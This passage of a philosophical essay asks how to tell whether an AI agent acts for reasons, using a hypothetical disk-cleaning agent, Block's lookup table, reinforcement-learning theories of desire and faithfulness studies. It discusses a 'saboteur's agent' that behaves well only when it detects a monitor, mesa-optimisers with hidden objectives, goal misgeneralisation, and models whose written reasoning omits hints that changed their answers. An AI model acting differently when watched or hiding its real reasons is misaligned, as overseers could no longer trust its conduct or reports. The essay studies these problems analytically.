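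An agent gives us more evidence than a chatbot, because its commitments concern what it does as well as what it writes. If the disk agent concedes that it should have copied a folder before deleting it, we can see whether it copies the next one. What it has written stays in its working memory during the job and can influence its later choices, so it may regulate its own behaviour in a way that a classifier with a separate explanation system can't. We would have to test whether it does, and a concession that had no effect on the next deletion would be strong evidence that it doesn't.

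An agent may be good at giving and defending reasons, but those reasons may not be the ones that moved it. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) defends AI-generated reasons on the ground that reasons in science and policy serve a social function, letting other people evaluate a claim, disagree with it and build on it, and don't have to report how anyone reached it. This is a fair description of a scientific paper. But the operator of the disk agent needs to predict what it will do, and a persuasive argument for sparing the folder doesn't help with that if the argument had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. Brandom's test also seems too strict as a general requirement for acting on reasons, since a dog that scratches at the door to get out can't defend its reasons.

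### Must a system feel the pull of its reasons?

Some philosophers think that no amount of sensible behaviour or conversation is enough without consciousness. Carissa Véliz describes algorithms as "moral zombies" and argues that an agent has to feel the pull of moral reasons to respond to them. A person who finds the last photographs of someone's mother on a disk might feel dread and hesitate. If the disk agent feels nothing, its hesitation may look like mere imitation.

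Semler replies by dividing responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities, none of which seems to require feeling. An agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and adjust its decision to fit. Aleks, for example, can go home by a quick route that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He has to notice that the quick route would injure someone, count that against taking it, and choose the slower one. A feeling may help him do this, but people also make moral decisions in a detached way, and sometimes they have to act against their feelings.

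Semler similarly argues that the mental states behind action don't have to involve feeling. For example, Kaitlyn uses her belief that Switzerland is a country when she takes her passport to Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything in particular.

These examples show that a conscious person can have beliefs and desires that she doesn't feel, but not quite that something with no consciousness could have them. A critic could say that Kaitlyn's belief counts as a belief partly because she can bring it to mind. But the critic would then need to explain why that matters, since the belief guides her packing just as well when she isn't thinking about it. Semler doesn't claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts. Having such concepts may require using them flexibly in many new combinations.

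Schmidt defends the idea that AI systems can have reasons while also taking consciousness seriously. In the interview, she suggests that real understanding and a real mind might depend on having a subjective perspective, and she is sceptical that current tools can produce one. This is consistent with the functional definition of motivating reasons that she and her colleagues gave in 2022, because that definition doesn't require awareness. On the interpretive account, consciousness would matter only if it affected how well we could explain a system's behaviour. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the account for questions about how we should treat machines, but the objection is weaker when we only want to know why a folder is still there.

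### Signs of over-interpretation

People can find a rational story for almost anything, so an interpreter needs to know when to stop looking for one. One warning sign is that the story doesn't help predict anything new. Suppose an operator says that an agent keeps each folder because it cares about data, and that it deleted each of the others because it believed the data was worthless. The only evidence for each belief is the deletion it is supposed to explain. A better interpreter would find out what the agent had read about the files and predict what it would do with a folder it hadn't yet reached.

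Another sign is that a simpler description, without beliefs or desires, predicts the behaviour just as well. Zerilli mentions a risk assessment tool that used 137 variables, although researchers could predict its ratings from just an offender's age and number of previous convictions. Zerilli takes this to show that a few beliefs can be enough for an accurate prediction. It could equally show that we don't need beliefs here, because a short formula would do. Likewise, if "skips folders over 30 gigabytes" fits everything the disk agent does, including with small unprotected folders and large protected ones, we don't need to credit it with a concern for backups.

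Interpreting the agent as acting for reasons gains an advantage when the simpler description starts to need exceptions. If the agent deletes large folders that have copies, spares small ones that don't, and offers to make a copy when there is room, a rule about size needs a new clause for each case. The interpretation meets Dennett's requirement because it covers all the cases with one aim and a few beliefs.

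A rival explanation that is harder to dismiss is that the agent merely does what a careful engineer in its training data would have done. This may predict its behaviour very well, but it is still a rational description. To work out what a careful engineer would do with an unfamiliar database, we have to adopt the intentional stance towards the engineer and consider what they would know and want. If the agent matches the engineer in every new situation, then on the interpretive account it has the engineer's reasons. The account implies the same about a vast look-up table with a sensible response stored for every situation, and many philosophers reject that conclusion.

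## Deciding whether goals must be represented inside the system

Anyone who denies that a vast look-up table could have an engineer's reasons must think that how a system produces its behaviour matters, as well as what it does. The architectural account is based on this idea, and the best-known argument for it is also about a look-up table.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite. The programmers keep only the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and store them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far,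 and so on. The machine can reply sensibly throughout any one-hour conversation, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of anything clever it types, such as a pun.

Block argues against a careful form of behaviourism that defines intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. The definition mentions a capacity because a paralysed person, or someone playing dumb, can be intelligent without being disposed to show it. The machine has this capacity, so if it has no intelligence, the definition is wrong. Block infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The argument also applies to behaviour other than conversation. If a robot's senses registered only a finite amount of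 detail, it could receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a response to each.

A lookup table that cleans disks is easier to imagine than a robot, because its inputs and outputs are all text. Each key would be a complete record of the commands and results so far, and its entry would be the next command. A careful team could make the table meet all five conditions for acting on a fact. But nothing in the table weighs the missing backup against the need for space. A programmer did that years earlier, while writing the entry. The missing backup was the programmer's reason for writing that entry, and it is hard to see how it could also be the table's reason for anything.

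Block supports the verdict with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn his method, we stop crediting him with the moves, even though they are just as good. But a trained agent's caution need not belong to its developers. Block accepts that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents worked hard to produce it.

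### Whether the table is a fair example

Nobody could build such a table. If the disk-cleaning version had to be ready for any of 1,000 messages at each of 20 steps, it would need about 10<sup>60</sup> entries, and the Earth contains only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes how Copeland and Proudfoot use this point to defend Alan Turing's proposal that a machine thinks if a judge can't tell its typed replies from a person's. They argue that the table is a problem only if the test is offered as a definition of thinking. Because the table will never exist, it doesn't count against the weaker claim that every machine in the actual world that passes the test thinks.

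This reply helps if dispositions are only evidence of an inner state. The larger the table would have to be, the stronger that evidence is, because an ordinary agent that handles thousands of unfamiliar disks well can't have stored every answer and must work some of them out. But if having a reason *consists* in having the dispositions, even an impossible machine is a counterexample, as long as we can coherently describe it.

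McDermott's own objection is more radical. Suppose scientists have a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up software by computing results in advance and storing them, and an automatic procedure could in principle turn the whole program into a table this way, without anybody thinking up the replies. McDermott argues that we should grant this table whatever mental states we would grant the original program. He thinks we resist this because we compare a person with the simple routine that searches the table, when we should compare a person with the whole table.

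McDermott is right that a lookup table needn't just repeat its programmers' thinking, and Block's argument depends heavily on the programmers' role. It is less clear that a table made from a program would keep the program's reasons. If the table was filled in by running the program on every possible history, the weighing of reasons happened during those runs, and the table only stores the results.

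Block admits that he can't say much about what richer kind of processing is needed for intelligence. He replies that we can reject a definition of life on which paper clips are alive without having a better definition to offer. This is a fair reply to behaviourists, but an investigator who opens up the disk agent needs to know what kind of processing to look for.

### Dretske's learned indicators

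Fred Dretske proposed that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought gets this control through learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions that a type of behaviour B must meet to count as action on this theory:

1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
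3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds them tasty, and gradually forms a connection between that state and pecking. The connection forms because the state occurs when red pellets are in view. For Dretske, the state therefore comes to represent red pellets, and what it represents helps explain why the bird pecks.

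In the disk agent, E is the lack of a backup and B is leaving the folder alone. An investigator would have to find a pattern of activity in the network that tends to occur when a folder has no backup, and show that it leads to refusals. They would also need the training history, because a scan of the finished network wouldn't show whether training strengthened this link because the pattern occurred when backups were missing.

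Dretske's conditions leave some cases unsettled. For example, if the unprotected folders in training usually had odd names, the conditions seem to allow the pattern to represent either the names or the missing backups. An investigator would have to go back to testing the agent's dispositions to decide which one it represents.

Dretske's theory excludes Block's lookup table, because its programmers supplied every connection and it learned none of them. It also excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that Dretske hadn't explained why the connection must come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin suggests that agents need some independence from what their designers knew, but concedes that a full justification would take more. Dretske once wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible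 because nothing artificial could be a product of learning, but neural networks seem to be both artificial and products of learning.

Butlin's main objection is that the theory is too permissive. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to label pictures of pandas by using an internal pattern that correlates with pandas. It meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

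### Learning from later consequences

When AlexNet classifies a picture, its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin argues that agents differ from AlexNet because their learning depends on how their outputs affect later inputs. On this view, an agent must have learned to produce some of its outputs because of what they make possible later.

The main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It learned by reinforcement, and used a function *Q*(*s*, *a*) to estimate the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action, the system adjusts its estimate in the direction of

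> *R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new state, *a*′ is the best action available there, and *γ* is a factor that discounts later rewards.

Suppose a disk agent learns in this way and earns 10 points for freeing space safely. Looking for a copy of a folder earns nothing in itself, so *R* is 0, and the agent's estimate for looking also starts at 0. But looking sometimes turns up a copy, and in that state the agent already values deletion at 10. With *γ* at 0.9, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for looking goes up. Over many jobs, the agent comes to look for copies because of what looking lets it do next.

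Engineers could record what this agent does in every state and train a second network to copy it, correcting each output separately. The copy would behave the same way, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to later consequences. On this view, whether something is an agent depends on its history as well as its current dispositions. Butlin even accepts that an exact replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent at first.

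The history matters to Butlin because it sets a standard by which a system's behaviour can succeed or fail. Natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood, and the right kind of learning gives a whole system a goal. This is a good reason to consult the training history when we want to know whether a refusal was a malfunction, but a weaker reason to deny that the copy refuses for the reason that the backup is missing. If the copy has the same inner states as the original, and the same changes to the backups would change what it does, then Butlin's view makes the two refusals different in kind even though the machines' present states are the same.

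Language models that only learn to predict the next word fail Butlin's test, because their outputs in training don't affect what they read next. Further training by reinforcement can change this. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, by 2024 Butlin had accepted that the Smallville characters are agents, and had no doubts about a design that evaluates its own attempts and learns from them.

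According to Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, the reinforcement learners that act for reasons are those that use a model of their environment to search ahead. One such algorithm, R-Max, learns one table that estimates which state will follow each action and another that estimates the reward in each state. Before it acts, it works through the possible sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps and begins the one with the highest total estimated reward.

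Block's machine and R-Max both rely on tables, but Block's machine looks up what to do, while R-Max looks up what would happen and then compares the results. If the disk agent worked like R-Max, an investigator should find a prediction that deletion would permanently destroy the files, an estimate of how bad that would be, and a comparison with the value of the free space. The prediction should depend on the missing backup, and the refusal should depend on the comparison.

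### Desires as states of a reward system

An agent that compares outcomes in this way might still not want any of them. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (not the Schroeder whose formula derives reasons from desires) offer a theory of wanting that also draws on reinforcement learning. Their central claim, quoted in Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), is that to have an intrinsic desire for P is "to constitute P as a reward". They use "reward" as a technical term for anything that triggers a certain kind of learning.

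In their example, Juan, a novice dancer, steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If the smile makes his brain release a positive learning signal, so that he becomes more likely to step back at that point in future, then the smile, or the approval behind it, is a reward for him, and he therefore wants it. The desire is a lasting feature of how his reward system is organised, which makes the system produce a learning signal whenever it represents his partner as approving. It isn't the signal itself, since people have desires while they sleep. Schroeder locates the human reward system in the midbrain's dopamine circuits.

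The theory handles Quinn's example of the man who turns on radios well. His disposition is a desire only if his reward system treats a playing radio as a reward, and nothing in Quinn's story suggests that it does. Pober points out that if we changed the story so that it did, the theory would imply that the man wants radios to be on.

The theory has the awkward consequence that the disk agent probably wants nothing, however carefully it behaves. A language model's connections usually stay fixed after release, so nothing that happens on the operator's disk triggers the learning that the theory requires. The signals that once shaped the agent came from separate training software, which doesn't run on the operator's machine. An investigator would therefore probably find no state in the agent that turns the survival of files into a learning signal.

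Pober's own version of the theory is easier to apply. A reward system constantly compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected, and Pober identifies desires with the states that *expect* reward. In his example, Marge is sure she will hate frog legs, tries them to please her host, and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs before she tasted them, while on Pober's version the desire can begin when her reward system learns to expect something good. Expectations can also outlast training, since a copy of DQN that no longer learns still has its estimates and acts on them. On Pober's version, an investigator would look in the disk agent for something similar, such as a state that assigns a higher value to outcomes in which the files survive and steers the agent towards them.

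According to the course slides, Butlin argues that a system can represent a goal without desiring it. To desire the goal, he says, the system must also use it in practical reasoning, and must have acquired its goals through processes that tend to make them fit together, as when frustration leads people to give up conflicting aims. The Smallville characters fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals. This condition plausibly describes people, but it seems strong as a requirement, since someone could surely have one desire that no such process had affected.

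### Unity of purpose

Some coherence among goals seems necessary. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea points out that interpretive accounts guarantee coherence, because they assign goals by finding a pattern in behaviour, and chaotic behaviour has no such pattern. Architectural accounts, which look for real inner representations, do not guarantee it, because a network could contain a dozen well-formed goals that constantly defeat one another. Shea argues that these accounts should therefore require mechanisms that keep a system from undermining itself.

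In Shea's example, a guest at a buffet wants both food and the respect of friends, and needs to trade these off at a fairly steady rate. Someone who passes up a second plate to keep up appearances and then eats greedily a minute later will end up with little of either. Shea thinks this danger grows as systems get better at working out how to reach each goal. He treats coherence as a matter of degree, and thinks people often fall short of it too.

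Suppose the disk agent spares a folder of photographs because the folder has no backup, then finds the only edited versions of those photographs in a temporary directory and wipes them to save a few megabytes. It may have represented the value of the files correctly at both steps, but nothing in it keeps the trade-off consistent from one step to the next. An investigator who followed Shea would look for a shared standard that affects many of the agent's choices, perhaps a common measure of how much a lost file matters compared with a gigabyte of space. An operator could detect the incoherence from the agent's behaviour, but would need to look inside the agent to learn whether a coherent record came from such a standard or from disks that posed few hard trade-offs.

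### Learned optimisers

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce a system with an objective of its own, different from the one its developers had trained it on. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside it, and they called an optimiser produced by training a "mesa-optimiser". If the disk agent were a mesa-optimiser, an investigator should find a search over options such as deleting, copying and asking, together with a stored objective that ranks them. That objective would favour outcomes in which the files survive. The saboteur's agent might have an almost identical search with the opposite objective.

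Critics of the definition soon objected that it is hard to say what counts as explicit, since it isn't obvious that anything in a human brain represents a goal explicitly. The definition also groups people who plan with simple procedures that improve a solution step by step. A later, looser account still emphasised inner processes but treated goal-directedness as a mixture of abilities that come in degrees, such as planning, caring about consequences, and keeping the same aim over time. It also described goals in terms of a system's own concepts. For example, a disk agent with the concept of something irreplaceable could extend its caution from folders to databases, while one whose nearest concept was "odd folder name" could not.

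Later findings support parts of this picture. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein cite work that traced the computation in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it picks rhyming words before it writes the lines that lead to them. So training a model to produce text can make it plan ahead to some extent, even if no one designed it to. But planning a rhyme doesn't require a lasting objective, and in another network, which had learned the board game Othello, researchers found a collection of rules of thumb working alongside a real model of the board.

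Agents have also changed where we might find goals. A coding agent's main objective is in the user's instructions, and the agent often writes a plan and follows it. Nobody wrote down the disk agent's caution about backups, so it is more like what the 2019 researchers had in mind.

A goal might also belong to a whole system without belonging to any part of it. In the online discussion *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one commenter argues that a system can achieve long-run goals even though the components doing the work don't want them, as seems to happen in corporations. For example, a cleanup system could consist of one model that lists folders, another that checks for copies and a third that deletes whatever the others approve. The system might very reliably protect files that have no copies, even though an investigator who examined each model would find no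 goal of protecting them.

### Why looking inside may not be enough

This difficulty arises for architectural accounts in general, because very different mechanisms can do the same job. Block imagines Martians who enjoy our films and write for our journals, but whose psychology works quite differently from ours. Denying that they are intelligent would be crude chauvinism. Block's doctrine avoids this because it says only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up every reply, rule out intelligence, not that intelligence requires one particular kind.

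Proposals that say which mechanism a goal requires are more open to objection. If desires had to be states of a dopamine system, no computer could have any, and probably no Martian could either. Pober avoids this problem by defining the reward system by what it computes. But a disk agent might protect files by a method that uses neither a reward system nor a search over plans. Failing to find one of these mechanisms is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no goals, unless we also know that the mechanism we did find works like Block's table.

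Cappelen and Dever raise the different problem of what makes an inner state represent one thing rather than another. In their mortgage example, Lucie asks what makes the number 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness, and points to one unit in the middle of the network whose output begins with 13,483. She can't tell from the arithmetic what either number is about. The bank's best answer is that the network learned from millions of old cases, each with a score from a human credit assessor. The same starting program might have learned to predict people's favourite films if the bank had trained it on different data.

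Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should be externalists about AI systems, which means explaining the content of a system's states by the system's relations to things outside it, including its causal history. They add that existing externalist theories fit human beings too closely and need adjusting before they apply to machines. If Cappelen and Dever are right, an investigator could map every connection inside the disk agent and still not know that a certain pattern was about backups.

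This is a serious objection to anyone who hopes to identify goals from a network's structure alone. It doesn't count against Dretske, whose conditions already refer to the environment and to learning. It also doesn't force us back to the behavioural account, because neither a system's history nor its wiring is part of its present dispositions. An externalist can still say that an inner state must *cause* the refusal, and use the agent's training only to find out what that state is about.

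### Behaviourism about an AI system's values

Some people who work on AI alignment would rather drop the question of whether a system "truly cares" about anything. One proposal is to discuss only reward functions, value functions (a system's estimates of how much reward will follow from each state) and the resulting behaviour. Nobody can say what observation would settle arguments about true caring, and the same is true of arguments about whether a language model truly understands. Under this proposal, we would work out how an agent that valued the operator's files would act in some new situation and how one that merely imitated such an agent would act, then put the system in that situation and observe what it does.

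The proposal makes an exception for deception. The saboteur's agent might spare unprotected folders whenever it detected a monitor and destroy them at other times. Its behaviour under observation would be perfect, so we would have to test its components separately. The proposal assumes that a deceptive system must contain something that scores outcomes by the system's hidden values, and that researchers could in principle find it.

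A behaviourist can accept this exception without adopting the architectural account. The saboteur's agent and the honest one have different dispositions, because they would act differently on an unmonitored machine. Deception hides this difference from us, but a behaviourist can consistently look inside the system to predict what an agent would do unobserved. Accepting the exception means conceding that inner structure is sometimes the best *evidence* of a system's values, but it leaves open whether those values consist of anything more than dispositions. For an operator deciding whether to trust an agent, the concession about evidence matters more than the open question.

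### A theorem about world models

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a theorem that connects dispositions with inner representations. It applies to agents that can pursue a wide range of goals, including goals with many steps, in an environment with finitely many states that they can fully observe. If such an agent does nearly as well at these goals as any agent could, its policy contains a model of the environment, in the sense that we can use its choices alone to estimate the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The estimates become more accurate as the agent fails less often and can handle goals with more steps. The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

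In the proof, we offer the agent pairs of goals. Suppose we want to know how reliable the agent takes a restore command to be. We tell it to aim for either at most *k* successes in 100 attempts or more than *k*, and to show by its first action which goal it has chosen. A competent agent will choose the more likely result. We then repeat this with different values of *k*. If the agent switches goals when *k* is about 90, it is acting as if the command works about 90 per cent of the time. We can reconstruct the whole model by offering similar choices for every action in every state.

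This result brings the behavioural and architectural accounts of belief closer together. An architectural theorist worries that a system might act as if it knew what deletion does while nothing inside it carried that information. The theorem rules this out for any sufficiently versatile agent. The accounts still differ, because the theorem applies to a policy no matter what produces it. An impossibly large lookup table could meet the theorem's conditions too. We could calculate a model of the disk from the table's entries, but the table would never use that model to work anything out.

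The theorem shows much less about an agent's goals, because the experimenter supplies them. It lets us infer what an agent expects from how it pursues aims that someone else has set, but not what it would pursue if nobody had set any. The disk agent and the saboteur's agent could contain exactly the same model, in which deleting the folder destroys the only copy of the files, even though one spares the folder and the other deletes it. To explain the difference, we need to know something about each agent that isn't in its model of the world.

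### Requiring both representations and dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein take a middle position on language models. They look for both inner representations and dispositions to act, because they hold that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of the two. Representations alone wouldn't be enough, because a system could represent the world in detail and still behave too chaotically to want anything.

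Goldstein and Levinstein gather conditions for representation from several theories. An inner state should carry information about the world, help to cause what the system does, and take part in reasoning that resembles ordinary human reasoning. Its structure should mirror the structure of what it represents, and it should have emerged from selection, which training can provide. They conclude that experiments on the internals of language models give strong evidence that these models meet all of these conditions.

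Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about dispositions to act. Coding agents break a large task into parts, test their work and try again when a plan fails, which looks like pursuing a goal. But users set these agents' goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and training may leave them with a patchwork of tendencies that a change in a prompt's wording can disturb. They regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

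They suggest two replies. Each session might involve a separate agent, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another, the next day, wants to write a good poem. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. The disk agent's operator could test the second reply, because an agent that wanted only to please would spare the folder for a careful operator and delete it for an impatient one, even if both stood to lose the same files.

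The middle position avoids the main weakness of each side. It excludes Block's table, which has the dispositions but not the right kind of inner states, and it excludes a disk agent whose network registers the missing backup perfectly but whose behaviour is unaffected by that information. However, a judge must then establish both the dispositions and the inner states, and the evidence for one may be much better than the evidence for the other. Goldstein and Levinstein think the inside of a language model is the more promising place to look, because researchers have complete access to it, as they never do with a human brain.

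The worry that users supply an agent's goals applies to only half of the disk case. The operator told the agent to clear space, so its pursuit of free space may just be obedience, but nobody told it to protect files that have no backup. If it protects them however the request is worded, and an inner state that represents the missing backup stops the deletion, then on the middle position there is a good case that the missing backup is the agent's own reason. If the caution disappears when the operator writes "quickly" in the instructions, the case is much weaker, even if the same inner state is still there.

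## Testing from outside which fact moved the system

An operator can test whether the word "quickly" weakens the disk agent's caution by running the agent many times with and without the word. The same method can show which fact about a folder makes the agent spare it. The method is hard to use on people because they remember earlier trials and start to wonder what the experimenter wants. With software, the operator can restore the disk, wipe the agent's notes and give it the same job a thousand times.

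### Varying one fact at a time

The procedure has five steps, and the later ones test several conditions from the earlier checklist.

1. *State the candidate fact and its rivals.* The candidate is that the folder has no backup. Its rivals include the folder's size, its odd name and the entry in the backup log. The operator should write down in advance what each of them predicts, because it is easy to explain any result afterwards.
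2. *Vary one thing at a time.* The operator first creates a backup and leaves the folder's name, size and age alone, then removes the backup and changes only the size, and so on.
3. *Vary the wording.* The agent should react in the same way to "no backup" and to "these files exist only on this disk".
4. *Introduce defeaters.* If a message explains that a script can regenerate the files, refusals should become rarer. The operator should also try an equally long message about something irrelevant, because any extra text might change what the agent does.
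5. *Try new settings.* An agent that responds to missing backups should be careful with a customer database that has no copy, even if it has only ever handled folders.

Step 2 can miss a reason when two reasons are each sufficient on their own. If the agent would refuse because the folder is large and would also refuse because the folder has no backup, it will still refuse when only one of those facts is removed. The operator therefore also has to change some facts together.

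The operator may also fail to think of the right rival. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search. Language models suggest features that might matter, the program produces versions of each input that differ in one feature, and statistical tests pick out the features that change decisions. In trials on three decision tasks with seven models, the program found effects of gender and race in hiring that earlier researchers had found by hand. It also found new effects, such as that of the formality of the writing, that the models' written reasoning did not mention.

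### An example with invented figures

Suppose the operator runs the disk agent 500 times in each of four conditions, with a log that is sometimes wrong. The table shows invented figures for how often the agent refuses to delete the folder.

| | The log lists no backup | The log lists a backup |
|---|---|---|
| No backup exists | 82% | 14% |
| A backup exists | 81% | 13% |

Changing what the log lists moves the refusal rate by 68 points, whether or not a backup exists, while changing whether a backup exists moves it by only 1 point, whatever the log lists. With this many runs, the margin of error on that second effect is about 3 points, so it may well be zero. When the log wrongly lists a backup, the agent fails to protect the only copy in 86% of runs.

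The agent's reliance on the log doesn't show that it cares only about the log. If the log is its only evidence, a person in its place who cared deeply about the files would produce the same table. The result is more informative if the agent could also have listed the contents of the backup drive. Then it either rarely looked or ignored what it found, and its command history would show which.

Next, the operator rewords the log without the word "backup". The entry, which is always accurate, is now either "These files exist only on this disk" or "These files also exist on another disk". The agent refuses in 47% of runs when there is no other copy and in 35% when there is one. The gap has shrunk from 68 points to 12, which suggests that much of the original effect came from the word. The agent refuses far more often than before when the files are safe, so its refusals now depend much less on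 the risk.

The new wording might be harder to understand. To check this, the operator can show the reworded line to fresh instances of the agent and ask whether a second copy of the files exists. If they nearly always answer correctly, the agent can understand the line but makes little use of it when deciding what to delete.

### A formal definition of intention

These trials can show that a fact changes what the agent does without showing what the agent is trying to achieve. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent.

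In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if the car were going to burn anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knows he will destroy it.

The formal version compares the agent's policy, *π*, with an alternative, *π′*. The agent intends a set of outcomes *Y* if

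> expected utility of *π* ≤ expected utility of *π′* with *Y* fixed as it would be under *π*

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the payout is worth 100 to Bob and the garage is worth 60. Burning the garage gives him 100. Keeping it while the payout is guaranteed gives him 160, so the payout passes the test. Keeping it while the car burns anyway gives him only 60, so the car's destruction fails. Fixing both outcomes also gives 160, but the payout alone was enough, so the definition leaves the car out. The full definition applies the same rule to the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, which excludes results that would have come about by luck.

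An observer usually doesn't know a machine's utilities, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version, in which the observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses the best policy, whatever the observer changes, and switches policies only when it gains something by switching.

The disk agent's operator could take a snapshot of the whole disk, so that anyone could undo a deletion, and tell the agent about it. If the agent then deletes the folder, it had been sparing the folder to preserve the files. Making a backup is the same kind of intervention. The definition therefore connects the missing backup to an aim, because without a backup the survival of the files depends on what the agent does.

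Real systems don't always choose the best policy, but Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 came close enough for the behavioural test to be useful. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. GPT-4 therefore met the definition of having intended the user to get help.

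Another exchange shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they "already know how to make" it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had been translating the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence, which was meant only to fix whether the user knew how to make them, probably also made GPT-4 notice what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm.

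A message about a snapshot could have the same problem, because the disk agent also learns from it that the operator is worried about mistakes. One solution is to send a message every time and vary only which folder the snapshot covers.

### Was the coin the reason for going right?

A well-known case of mistaking what moved a system comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. The trained agent still handled the obstacles well, but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system's abilities carry over to new conditions but it pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

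The coin was apparently never this agent's reason for going right. Ward and colleagues point out that the agent kept heading for the end even when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it. The coin does help explain why training rewarded running to the right, just as extra food helps explain why the cuckoo chick pushes out the other eggs. Nobody could have discovered this by watching the original levels, where the agent always got the coin by reaching the end.

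Agents that had trained with coins in many places went to the coin wherever it was, and no longer made for the end of the level when it was right in front of them. By the behavioural definition, they intended to get the coin. For the original agent, the experiment shows only that getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own. A stronger verdict would require checking every combination of outcomes, which would be infeasible.

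Language-model agents now take many of their goals from written instructions, but training can still teach them to rely on correlations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that its models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. One of its remedies is to take an ordinary training task, make it impossible for a legitimate reason, and reward the model only for accepting failure. Like moving the coin, this separates two things that usually go together, in this case finishing the task and respecting its limits.

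Anthropic trained one version of its model Claude Mythos 5 on a wider range of tasks that teach such limits. In simulated tests, this version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and the final version averaged about 4.1. Another model scored the tests, and there were only a dozen scenarios, so the direction of the difference matters more than the exact figures. As in CoinRun, more varied training seems to have helped.

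### Reasons that models leave out

It would be much quicker to ask the agent why it spared the folder, or to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

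The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also depended on the hint: when the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, models acknowledged it only 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when the hint supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Final answers revealed much less than reasoning did. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. An operator who reads only the disk agent's closing message could therefore miss a lot that appears in its reasoning.

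These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. For the professor hint, Young got 53.9% from a judge that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and 97.3% from a method that usually counted a mere mention of it. Young's rate for the model DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, while a 2025 study with similar hints had reported 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and different standards of judging. The difference is therefore weak evidence that models have become more candid.

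Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that three small models left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases in which it changed their answer. They argue that an omission may only make an explanation incomplete. When they sampled the reasoning 16 times, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, but the other two had less than a 50% chance. Extra samples made little difference for hints in the question's metadata.

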